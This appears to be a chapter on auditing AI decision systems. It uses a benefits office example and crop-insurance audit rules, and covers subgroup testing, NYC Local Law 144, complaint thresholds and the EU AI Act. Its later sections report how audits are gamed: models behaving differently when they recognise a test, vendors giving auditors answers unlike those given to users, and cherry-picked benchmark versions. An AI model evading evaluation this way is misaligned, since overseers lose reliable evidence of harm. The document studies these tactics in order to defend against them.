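The irregular earnings group was convenient because someone had recorded it. To find groups that nobody has named, the auditor can first ask caseworkers which applications the AI system handles badly and read refusals that the tribunal overturned. A statistical search can then sort reviewed cases by every recorded attribute, such as language, type of work and how the person applied.

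Checking one attribute at a time can miss harm completely. Suppose the office has 25,000 applicants in each combination of two languages and two ways of applying, and the same 2,000 wrongful refusals as before:

| Rate of wrongful refusal | Paper form | Online form | Both forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Spanish | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Both languages | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The rates are equal for both languages and for both forms, yet all the harm falls on people who applied in English on paper or in Spanish online. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem and proves that searching every group that a set of attributes can define is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary machine-learning methods can often find the badly treated groups in practice. Later methods can also find groups that do not match any recorded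 attribute, as in the 2026 study of a system that detects enlarged hearts.

The more groups the auditor checks, the more will look bad by chance. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 20 groups on their own and another 180 in pairs. If the office treated all 200 groups equally, a test with the usual 5 per cent significance level would flag about ten of them. A deployer could dismiss a real finding as one of those ten, and the auditor would need further evidence to show otherwise.

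One solution is to search and test on different cases:

1. The auditor divides the reviewed cases at random into two halves.
2. In one half, the auditor searches freely and makes a short list of groups with high harm rates, leaving out any below a minimum size.
3. The auditor writes the list down before looking at the other half.
4. In the other half, the auditor tests only the groups on the list.

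Testing five groups instead of 200 makes chance findings much less likely, but each half of the data contains only half the harmed people, so harm in a small group may be hard to confirm.

Another solution is to correct for the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the results by p-value, smallest first. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups were equal. With 200 tests, the method compares the smallest p-value with 0.00025 (0.05 ÷ 200), the next with 0.0005, and so on up to 0.05. It accepts the last result that falls below its limit and all those ranked before it. This aims to keep the expected share of false findings among the accepted results to 5 per cent. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) describes a method that sets limits on the disparities in many groups at once, so an auditor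 can also state which groups the system appears to treat adequately.

The correction can change the findings considerably. In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues tested 772 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a large and statistically significant difference in how often the software recommended these applicants. The uncorrected test flagged 136 positions, or 17.6 per cent, and the corrected test flagged 10.6 per cent. Some of the positions that dropped out probably had a real problem that the data could not establish. An auditor can report both figures and use the uncorrected list to decide where to look next.

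### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires a group metric in bias audits of automated tools that employers use to screen job candidates or employees up for promotion. An independent auditor must evaluate the tool impartially and test it for disparate impact. The employer needs an audit from within the past year and must publish a summary of the results. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the detailed method.

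The metric is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

In the city's example, a tool selects 44 per cent of Black applicants and 52 per cent of white applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median.

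Auditors must calculate the ratio for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations guard against the problem Kearns and colleagues described, but only for these attributes. Such an audit can't show that a tool rejects older applicants or people with career gaps.

The ratio also cannot detect harm that falls equally on everyone. If a faulty update cut the selection rate in every category from 50 to 10 per cent, every ratio would remain 1. The ratio does not show whether any particular rejection was wrong, either.

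The city sets no trigger for the index. US federal guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination if the difference is also statistically significant. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the city's law requires no specific action after a bad result. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

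#### Very small categories

An auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The published summary must then justify the omission and give the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader could still work out the ratio.

In the city's main example, only Native American or Alaska Native women who are not Hispanic have a ratio below the federal threshold of 0.8. The tool selected 7 of these 17 women, which gives a ratio of 0.789. They make up about 0.7 per cent of the applicants, so the auditor could omit their category. There is a good statistical reason to allow this, since selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

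A minimum number of people would deal with noise better than a percentage, though, because noise depends on the number of people. Another of the city's examples has 168 applicants in its combined categories, and 2 per cent of them is about three people, so the auditor has to report ratios for two categories of four people each. One ratio is 1.00 and the other is 0.67, and the difference is due to one person's score. In a dataset as large as pymetrics's, with 3.4 million applicants, an auditor could omit a category of 67,000 people, even though its selection rate would be very precise.

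#### Pooled data from many employers

The rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. According to the department's answers, the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of job. An employer that supplied 1 per cent of the records can therefore publish the same ratios as the others, even if its own results were much worse.

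Pooling positions can hide much of a tool's adverse impact, as the pymetrics data show. Over all positions, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found the adverse impact described above, and the affected positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. Grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all of it again. They recommend that auditors calculate the ratio for each position and note that the city's guidance does not address the difference.

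Their figures probably understate the problem. About 60 per cent of applicants had not reported their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported it. New York's auditors face the same gap, because the city does not allow them to infer a missing race or sex. They must report how many people they left out.

#### Enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's office called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The Comptroller's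 staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

These are possible failures to meet the law's requirements to publish an audit or notify candidates, for example, so they do not show how many tools discriminate. But some employers may have published nothing, so the absence of a published bad result is weak evidence of fair treatment. The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Separately, New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

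## Adding complaints and individual case checks

Even with better groups, the benefits office's two triggers together missed 28 per cent of the applicants the office had wrongly refused. Those applicants may know things the auditor does not. One may remember handing over the payslip that is missing from her file, just as a farmer can see that her maize has died even when a satellite index indicates a near-normal harvest. Some insurance contracts let farmers challenge the index, and India's national scheme inspects individual farms after certain kinds of damage.

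### The audit rule

Researchers at the University of California, Davis recommend adding an audit rule to index insurance. This is a contract clause under which enough complaints oblige the insurer to measure losses on the ground. The "audit" here is a measurement of crops. MRR Innovation Lab describes the procedure:

1. The index does not reach its trigger, but farmers believe that their area has lost enough to qualify for a payment. They tell the insurer.
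2. The contract can set a minimum share of farmers who must complain. Once complaints reach it, the insurer has to send an agronomist.
3. The agronomist cuts and measures samples of mature crops from local farms and works out the area's average yield.
4. If the average loss is large enough under the contract, the insurer pays every covered farmer in the area, including those who never complained. Otherwise it pays nobody.

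Without such a rule, an insurer or a charity sometimes makes a voluntary (ex-gratia) payment when an index has clearly failed. This helps the farmers who receive it, but they cannot rely on another payment the next time the index fails. An AI deployer that compensates people after bad publicity leaves everyone else with the same uncertainty. Under the audit rule, farmers can enforce an obligation instead of relying on the insurer's goodwill.

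Farmers have no reason to complain when an index overpays them, so audits based on complaints reduce misses but not false alarms. Audits also cost money. In *Improving the quality of index insurance with a satellite-based conditional audit contract*, Flatnes, Carter and Mercovich (2018) simulated this trade-off using ten years of rice yields reported by 323 farmers in north-eastern Tanzania. In their model, farmers request an audit only when the payment falls short of the area's loss by more than a set margin.

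With the satellite index alone, the shortfall in poor years was 79 per cent of what perfect area-yield insurance would have paid, after premiums. Adding audits reduced the shortfall to 43 per cent, assuming each audit cost a tenth of the insured sum and the margin was also a tenth. But if farmers requested an audit over every small discrepancy, the higher premiums could leave them worse off than with no audits.

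### Experience in Mozambique, Tanzania and Zambia

The simulation assumes that farmers know their area's average yield and complain whenever an audit would benefit them. Real farmers were more hesitant. Boucher, Carter and colleagues (2021), in *Bundling Genetic and Financial Technologies for More Resilient and Productive Small-scale Agriculture*, tested insurance with an audit rule in a trial in Mozambique and Tanzania. Farmers bought drought-tolerant maize seed with insurance included. They were due replacement seed for the next season if early-season rainfall was too low or if the predicted yield for their zone of two or three villages fell below 60 per cent of its historical average.

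If neither happened but more than 30 per cent of a zone's farmers complained, the insurer had to arrange an audit. Farmers in Mozambique could complain by free text message, but the researchers had the impression that they were generally reluctant to. In the second year, the researchers also asked government extension agents, who advise farmers, to check the satellite estimates. Several audits led to payouts, but Boucher and colleagues conclude that the process needs more work.

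The trial's index needed a backstop. Judged against yields that farmers remembered from earlier years, it would have missed 3 of 14 bad years in Mozambique's zones and 20 of 35 (57 per cent) in Tanzania's. AMA Innovation Lab gives a much lower failure rate of 13 per cent for severe losses in Tanzania. The 57 per cent figure is easier to trust because Boucher and colleagues give the counts behind it.

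The researchers estimated how much the audits would add to payouts, and the insurers included that cost in the premium. The insurance raised the price of seed by about 20 per cent, and the audit rule accounted for only part of that increase. Some farmers may be willing to pay more for such a rule. In an experiment in Mali that MRR Innovation Lab cites, farmers would have paid extra for a hypothetical contract without the uncertainty of basis risk.

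IRI, a climate research institute at Columbia University, estimated the effect of adding yield audits to the Zambian government's weather insurance (IRI, 2023). Weather insurance alone would have covered about 30 per cent of the risks that farmers reported from past years, and audits would have raised this to between 50 and 60 per cent. Premiums would rise by about 25 per cent to cover the additional claims.

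IRI also tested an audit rule on the 2021/22 season that relied on extension officers' reports instead of farmers' complaints. The rule called for an audit wherever the weather insurance had not paid and officers described conditions as much worse than usual. It selected 25 districts, about a fifth of the country's total, and roughly half of those districts had yields low enough for a payment. An auditor could similarly treat caseworkers' reports as a good reason to review a branch, though many of the reviews will find nothing unusual.

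### The lone farmer and India's farm-level checks

If hail flattens one farm and spares the rest, an audit will show a normal average yield for the area and the insurer will owe nothing, even if every neighbour complains on that farmer's behalf. The audit rule corrects design error in the index but does not cover losses confined to individual households, so it could not have helped with roughly half of the severe household losses in Marsabit, which even a perfect index would have missed.

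India's Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana deals with this by assessing different causes of loss differently. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana* (2026), the scheme uses the area's yield to assess losses from causes such as drought, pests and disease. For damage that can strike a single farm, including hail, landslides, cloudbursts, flooding and natural fire, it assesses the individual farm under specified conditions. It also covers crops that a cyclone or unseasonal rain ruins while they dry in the field, for up to 14 days after harvest. India's separate weather-index scheme lets states add farm-level cover for hail and cloudbursts.

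The farmer has to start the process by reporting damage. SBI General, an Indian insurer, says it appoints a surveyor within 48 hours of the report. Because surveyors visit only farms with reported damage, the scheme avoids most of the expense that makes loss-based insurance impractical for small farms.

The losses that qualify have changed over time. The government once excluded damage by wild animals because it considered such losses preventable, according to an answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament. It later let states add this cover at their own expense, with an assessment of each farm. The Statesman's *Relief for farmers* reports that the scheme would cover wild animal damage and the flooding of paddy fields as local risks from the 2026 monsoon season. Farmers must report the loss within 72 hours through an app, with geotagged photographs. A farmer with a valid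 claim but no smartphone could find that hard to do.

### Reporting harm from AI systems

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose something close to an audit rule for AI, an idea they first set out in 2025. Under their proposal, people report problems with a particular AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action.

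Anyone the system affects could report, including people who never use it. For a hospital's AI scribe, which writes up medical appointments, that might mean patients as well as staff. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity. A developer can fix a fault quickly, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them private. An outside body can bring legal or public pressure, but it knows little beyond what people tell it and may run out of money. A hospital or benefits office falls between the two, because it can change how its staff use the system and press the supplier for repairs.

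The pattern of reports that leads to action depends on the harm. A hospital might act when reports show that its AI scribe tends to make mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule. In VAERS, the US vaccine reporting system, officials investigate when a side effect appears more often than its usual rate would explain. A single report to VAERS proves little, because people also fall ill after vaccination for unrelated reasons.

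Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind for AI in mainstream use. Existing projects each lack part of what they propose:

- Incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so they cannot show how often one system fails.
- Bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults, usually deal with each fault separately.
- Anthropic's Clio groups conversations with its Claude models by topic, but it draws on chats in general, not on reports of harm.

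There are also practical obstacles. Developers do not have to act on what the reports show, and outside projects often depend on temporary grants.

Combining the reports matters because an organisation can answer every complaint and still miss a common cause. Dai and colleagues give the example of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes complaints to banks that must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in the bureau's database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation resulting from this work.

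Social media is a poor substitute for a reporting system. Users' posts helped get the sycophantic GPT-4o update withdrawn, but its flattery was easy to illustrate and affected almost everyone. Posts about a fault that harms a few thousand people with irregular earnings are unlikely to become popular.

### How many complaints should lead to a review

The Tanzanian threshold of 30 per cent would be useless at the benefits office. A severe drought damages most farms in a zone, so many farmers have reason to complain. In the 90 branch-months where the branch trigger did not fire, 1,400 applicants were wrongly refused, or about 16 of the 1,000 applicants in each. Even if all 16 complained, they would be less than 2 per cent of the branch's applicants.

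Suppose instead that three complaints in a month lead staff to reread all of a branch's refusals. If each of the 16 people has the same chance c of complaining, and they decide independently, then

chance of at least three complaints = 1 − (1 − c)¹⁶ − 16c(1 − c)¹⁵ − 120c²(1 − c)¹⁴

The three subtracted terms are the chances of no complaints, one complaint and two complaints. The result depends heavily on how many people complain:

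| | 5% of harmed people complain | 20% of harmed people complain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected complaints per branch-month | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Chance of at least three | 4% | 65% |
| Missed applicants whom the reviews would find | about 60 | about 910 |
| Miss rate, originally 70% | 67% | about 25% |

If the number of harmed people varies around 16 from one branch-month to another, the 65 per cent falls to about 60 per cent. Either way, quadrupling the complaint rate makes a review about 15 times as likely. Two branches could therefore treat applicants equally badly while staff review one branch in about two months out of three and the other hardly ever.

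The higher complaint rate also creates a lot of work. Staff would review about 58 of the 90 branch-months and reread about 11,700 refusals, or about 13 for every harmed person found. Raising the threshold to five complaints would reduce the chance of a review from 65 to 20 per cent, and staff would find correspondingly fewer harmed people.

Complaint thresholds work much better when harm is concentrated. In the second version of the benefits example, a bad branch-month contained 100 wrongful refusals. Even if each person refused had only a 5 per cent chance of complaining, the chance of at least three complaints would be 88 per cent. Audit rules in farming are likewise good at detecting disasters that many neighbours share.

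### False and organised complaints

These calculations leave out people who complain about correct decisions. A typical branch-month where the trigger did not fire also contains about 184 correct refusals. If only 2 per cent of those applicants complained, there would be a 71 per cent chance of at least three complaints from them alone. Most branches would then reach the threshold whether or not anyone had been harmed.

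It is better to count upheld complaints, where a reviewer has checked the case and found the refusal wrong. Someone has to examine every complaint, but the office should do that anyway for the applicant's sake. If there are too many to examine, the auditor can check a random sample and estimate how many of the rest are justified.

To discourage unfounded complaints, Flatnes and colleagues also suggest charging farmers for an audit if it shows that the index was right. A benefits office shouldn't copy this, because a fee would also put off people with good cases. Its applicants have little money, and many cannot tell whether a refusal was wrong until someone reviews it.

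Organised complaints are harder to judge. Dai and colleagues compare the danger to review bombing, where a crowd floods a website with hostile ratings. The audit rule offers some protection because farmers gain nothing from a false campaign unless the crop measurements support it. Similarly, a campaign against the benefits office should be able to prompt a review but not decide its result. The office can check that each complaint relates to a real decision and remove duplicates.

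An auditor should not dismiss complaints just because they arrive together or use the same wording. Fifty people may have used one template because an advice centre helped them all. Organised reporting can also produce good evidence. Dai and colleagues describe FairFare, a project that collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers. The data helped the drivers organise and influenced legislation.

### Testing whether harm is concentrated in a group

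Complaints are more informative when someone compares the groups they come from with the groups that use the system. Doctors first noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in individual patients after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the added risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysing the reports by demographic group could have confirmed this sooner.

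They describe a statistical test, published separately in 2025, that does this as reports arrive. Each report needs to include only the person's demographic information. The test starts by assuming that no group suffers disproportionate harm, and the administrator acts once the reports give enough evidence against that assumption. Because the test is sequential, the administrator can check the result repeatedly without increasing the overall risk of a false finding, whereas an ordinary 5 per cent test repeated every week would eventually flag a group by chance.

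The administrator also has to assume a limit on how much complaint rates can differ between groups. Otherwise a group that complains readily would look like one that suffers more harm.

A simple version for the benefits office shows how such a test can work. Applicants with irregular earnings make up 4 per cent of all applicants. Suppose the auditor allows for them being up to twice as likely as others to make a justified complaint after the same treatment. Without any disproportionate harm, they would send at most 7.7 per cent of upheld complaints (0.08 ÷ 1.04). The auditor wants to notice if the share is more like 30 per cent, and keeps a score that starts at 1:

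- Each upheld complaint from this group multiplies the score by 3.9 (0.30 ÷ 0.077).
- Each upheld complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.76 (0.70 ÷ 0.923).
- The auditor starts a review if the score reaches 20.

If the group suffers no disproportionate harm and people complain independently, the chance that the score reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, however long the auditor keeps counting. Three upheld complaints from the group among the first six would be enough for the score to reach 20.

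In the running example, this group suffered 1,200 of the 2,000 wrongful refusals. If all harmed people were equally likely to complain, it would send 60 per cent of the upheld complaints. Equal treatment could produce that share only if the group's members were 36 times as likely as other applicants to complain. An auditor would therefore notice a disparity this large even with a quite badly wrong assumption about complaint rates, but might miss a small one.

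Dai and colleagues note that extending sequential tests beyond a single hypothesis raises unsolved technical problems. A crude solution for a short list of groups is to raise the limit. For five groups, raising it from 20 to 100 keeps the overall chance of a false finding at 5 per cent but requires more evidence for each group. A coordinated campaign can still distort the score, because the people in it have not decided independently to complain.

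### People who never complain

A farmer can see a dead crop, but someone harmed by an AI system may have no comparable evidence. The patients whom a cost-based algorithm left out of extra care would not have known that equally ill people had received it. An applicant who is refused benefits at least learns of the refusal, but she may believe it is correct or not know that AI drafted it.

Refusal letters can help with this by giving the main reason for the decision, listing the evidence the office used and explaining how to challenge the decision. They should also mention the AI system, but the complaint form shouldn't ask applicants to show that AI caused the error. Most applicants cannot know that, and the office has the records to find out.

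Other people know that something went wrong but don't complain. They may have no phone, speak another language or fear that a complaint will count against their next application. The office can accept complaints by phone, by post and in person, and let an adviser or relative complain for someone else. Caseworkers can also report suspected errors, as extension agents did in the African trial. These measures won't make complaint rates equal, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a branch treats people well. The auditor still needs random case review to estimate how many people were harmed.

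The Press Information Bureau reports that India's crop insurance helpline has resolved over 2.6 million grievances since January 2024, a resolution rate of 99.66 per cent. That rate does not show how many farmers got the money they were owed. The benefits office should publish the number of complaints it received and the share it upheld, broken down by group where the numbers are large enough.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

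A threshold is unsuitable for harm that is very severe but rare. If an AI system contributes to one death a year, waiting for a pattern of complaints would be indefensible. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act therefore requires providers, broadly the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to report each serious incident to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and quick action among its aims.

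The duty misses different harms than a complaint system does. It depends on the provider learning of the event and connecting it to the AI system, and the draft guidance covers how to judge both, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. A provider might also not consider one wrongful refusal serious enough to report, even if the benefits office had made the same mistake 2,000 times. Complaint counts are better at detecting this repeated, moderate harm.

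The reporting duty is not yet in practical effect. In 2025 the Commission expected it to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, now gives these dates for incident reporting:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits
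- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, listed in Annex I

The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, but it does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the reporting duty applies only to those systems. If a benefits office's AI system was on the market before December 2027, the office and the provider have even longer to comply, until 2 August 2030, because the system is for a public authority. Some incident reports will go to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

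Article 85 of the Act also lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the authority that supervises AI products. The authority must take complaints into account, but no number of them obliges it to investigate, whereas the African insurance contract requires an investigation once complaints reach 30 per cent. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation may help them prepare an appeal, but Article 86 does not itself give them a way to reverse the decision.

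### A design for the benefits office

The benefits office needs a way to correct individual decisions and a way to find the causes they share. It can use the same complaints for both.

Anyone affected by a decision can complain, and so can advisers and caseworkers. The office records the branch, the date, the version of the AI system and, if the applicant agrees, details such as language and type of earnings. It also keeps the case files and AI drafts long enough to check late complaints. A damaged crop is gone after the harvest, but a decision can still be checked later unless the deployer has deleted the evidence.

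In an individual appeal, one complaint is enough to have a person re-examine the case. The reviewer should not have worked on the original decision, should be able to ask for missing documents and must have the power to change the result. If the refusal was wrong, the office pays what it owes, whatever the branch's failure rate. This appeal is the counterpart of India's farm-level assessment.

Appeals are also an efficient way to find harm. If 20 per cent of the 1,400 missed applicants appealed, along with 2 per cent of the applicants the same branches had correctly refused, reviewers would read about 610 cases and correct 280. They would read roughly two cases for each person helped, compared with 13 under the branch reviews. But appeals alone would leave the other 1,120 people without their money.

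The office agrees in advance which findings require a systemic review that looks beyond the individual complaints. In this example, they could be three upheld complaints from one branch in a month, or a score of 20 in the test for a group. A single case of very serious harm, such as an eviction after a wrongful refusal, should also be enough. The agreement names who will carry out the review and sets a deadline, so that the office cannot treat it as optional.

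Staff then have to choose which refusals to reread based on the cause. If caseworkers at one branch are at fault, staff reread that branch's refusals. If the AI system misreads irregular earnings, they reread the refusals of all applicants with such earnings, at every branch. The office corrects all the wrongful refusals it finds, including those of people who never complained, just as an insurer pays every covered farmer in a zone after an audit confirms the loss.

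## Protecting the metric from manipulation

Rainfall insurance preserves a farmer's incentive to farm well, because she cannot make it rain less across a whole district and she keeps anything extra she grows. But tying payouts to district rainfall also creates basis risk, because a payout may not match her own losses.

An AI auditor accepts the same kind of mismatch but may get no protection from manipulation in return, because the deployer often chooses the metric, supplies the data and can change the system under audit.

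### The Colorado rain gauges

Rainfall insurance payouts are independent of policyholders only if policyholders can't tamper with the gauges. Between July 2016 and June 2017, two farmers from Springfield, Colorado, and their accomplices tampered with gauges to make them record too little rain. *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, reports that they covered some gauges with farm equipment, filled others with silicone, cut wires and tipped over collecting buckets. The Colorado Sun reports that they had collected about $3 million in insurance payments by the end of June 2017.

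Weather service staff had seen storm clouds over the area on days when the gauges recorded nothing, and technicians found more than a dozen blocked or damaged gauges that spring. But the local director told The Colorado Sun that no one in her office had thought people were responsible. Fraud investigators at the US Department of Agriculture had separately seen warning signs in the insurance records, and early in 2017 they visited her office to share information. A farmhand who had covered some of the gauges later became a whistleblower.

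Both farmers pleaded guilty. They received prison terms of two and six months and agreed to pay a $3.5 million civil settlement and $3.1 million in restitution. The farmhand claimed that the tampering went back to at least 2010, but time limits on prosecution hampered the investigation of earlier years.

Such cases seem to be rare, since the director had seen no other in 31 years. But this one shows that rainfall insurance is safe only while someone other than the policyholder controls the gauge. In an audit, the deployer often has access to all the equivalents of the gauge, including the list of cases, the files, the reviewers' checklist and the version of the AI system under test.

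### Who gains from a false reading

A farmer gains when the trigger fires, so a dishonest one creates false alarms. An AI developer or deployer gains when the trigger doesn't fire, because an intervention takes staff time, delays a launch or attracts bad publicity, so a dishonest one creates misses.

Misses are harder to expose than false alarms. An insurer loses money whenever it pays out for a drought that didn't happen, so it has a reason to look for fraud. When a deployer hides a wrongful refusal, the loss falls on an applicant who may not know that the refusal was wrong.

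In Lichtenberg and Iglesias Martínez's model, farmers who can set their own trigger choose one that pays only after severe losses, accepting more uncovered losses for a cheaper premium. This is reasonable because the farmer who saves the money also bears the losses. When an AI deployer picks a trigger that rarely fires, however, the deployer saves money while applicants bear the harm it misses.

The audited party can distort a result by choosing a flattering metric, selecting what the auditor tests, raising the score without reducing harm, or reporting falsely. Only false reporting is plainly dishonest, since the others can happen when staff simply prefer whichever result looks best.

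### Choosing a flattering metric

A small change in a metric's definition can change how models rank. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, used to score AI agents on how quickly they recovered after a failed computer command. The score covered only sessions with failures, so an agent that never failed got no credit for avoiding them. In October 2026 Arena switched to counting failures per command and changed how it detected them, and many models moved in the ranking, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena changed the definition to improve the measure, but a vendor allowed to choose could pick whichever definition favored its model.

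Companies can also change how they run a standard test. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran a software engineering benchmark on OpenAI's o1 model and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had adjusted the test. Reiter thinks the adjustment was perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

At the benefits office, the vendor might propose counting a refusal as wrong only if the file already proves that the applicant was entitled to the money. This rigorous-sounding definition would exclude everyone whose payslip the AI system never requested. The auditor should settle the definition before anyone sees results under the alternatives.

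### Selecting the model version

On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these comparisons and 243 models. They found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions of their models and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4.

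Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality because every score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for those two scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from the noise. If 27 identical models each had a margin of error of 20 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

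LMArena had a better case against the paper's larger estimates. In one passage, Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another, about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena objected that these figures depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In its own analysis, LMArena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would disappear as new votes came in. It also denied favouring large companies and said any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits models to it.

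A company can also submit a version of its model that the public never gets. In April 2025, LMArena said that the Llama 4 model Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also promised to add the publicly available version and tighten its rules (quoted in Willison, 2025).

LMArena then promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to publish a list of retired models from June 2025 and all the votes behind the leaderboard from July. In September 2025 it began labeling the scores of models it had tested before release "preliminary" until enough new votes came in. Under its April 2026 policy, the company can list a model shortly before public release only if the developer confirms in writing that the listed and released versions are identical.

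Fresh votes remove most of the inflation in the score. But the April 2026 policy still lets companies test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and set a public limit on private versions. The policy does neither, so a reader cannot tell how many versions a company tried before the one on the leaderboard.

### Selecting the cases

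The same trick works with samples of decisions. Suppose a branch of the benefits office has an underlying failure rate of 3 per cent. If its manager draws ten random samples of 100 files and reports only the one with the fewest failures, the reported rate will average about 0.7 per cent, even though all the files are genuine.

A deployer who picks individual files can manipulate the metric more. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies how far a company could improve its impact ratio, the measure New York City uses, by choosing which records to hand over. The paper assumes that a regulator can compare the sample with the full data using seven statistical tests, and that the company knows the tests.

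In artificial data on bank account fraud, the true ratio was 0.35. A sample of a tenth of the records could show a perfect ratio of 1 and pass every test. When the sample had to contain a fifth of the records, the highest ratio it could show undetected was 0.80, which would still meet the usual threshold. The results varied a lot between datasets. In an employment dataset with a true ratio of 0.30, the company could reach only 0.37 undetected.

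Lafargue and colleagues say deception was easy in the fraud data because the outcome occurred in about 1 per cent of records, so a few changes were enough. Wrongful refusals are about as rare at the benefits office, so a statistical check that a sample looks representative cannot replace having the auditor draw it.

### Improving the score without reducing harm

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. His original observation fits an audit better than the popular version of Goodhart's law, which is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The benefits office's quality check is useful only because its failure rate tends to rise with wrongful refusals. Staff under pressure to lower the failure rate may do so in ways that leave those refusals unchanged, such as tidying the files.

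A Reuters investigation, republished in Carrier Management (2025), describes a case of this kind at Meta. Meta staff realised that Japanese regulators were searching the company's public advertisement library to judge how well it dealt with scams. According to internal documents, staff set out to manage the "prevalence perception" of scam advertisements. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find these advertisements. According to the summary of the investigation in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they returned.

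Meta's spokesman denied intending to mislead. He argued that fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platform, according to Identity Week, which also cites a 50 per cent fall in scams reported by users. Deleting a scam protects the people who would have seen it. But once staff clean up exactly what regulators search for, those searches no longer indicate how many scams remain elsewhere. The fall in user reports is better evidence, provided reporting a scam stayed as easy as before.

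Training can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from Chatbot Arena. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters.

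The company also defended such training in principle, saying in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if it helps models match millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is reasonable if the aim is to please users, but it doesn't help an auditor looking for harm, since people also liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Arena cited this as a weakness of fixed benchmarks in an announcement reported in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

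### False reporting

An audited company can also give the auditor answers that its system would not give to ordinary users. Godinot and colleagues calculate how few it would need to change. Suppose the auditor submits cases from two groups and compares how often each gets a favourable decision. Then

smallest possible number of changed answers = (true gap − permitted gap) × number of cases in the smaller group

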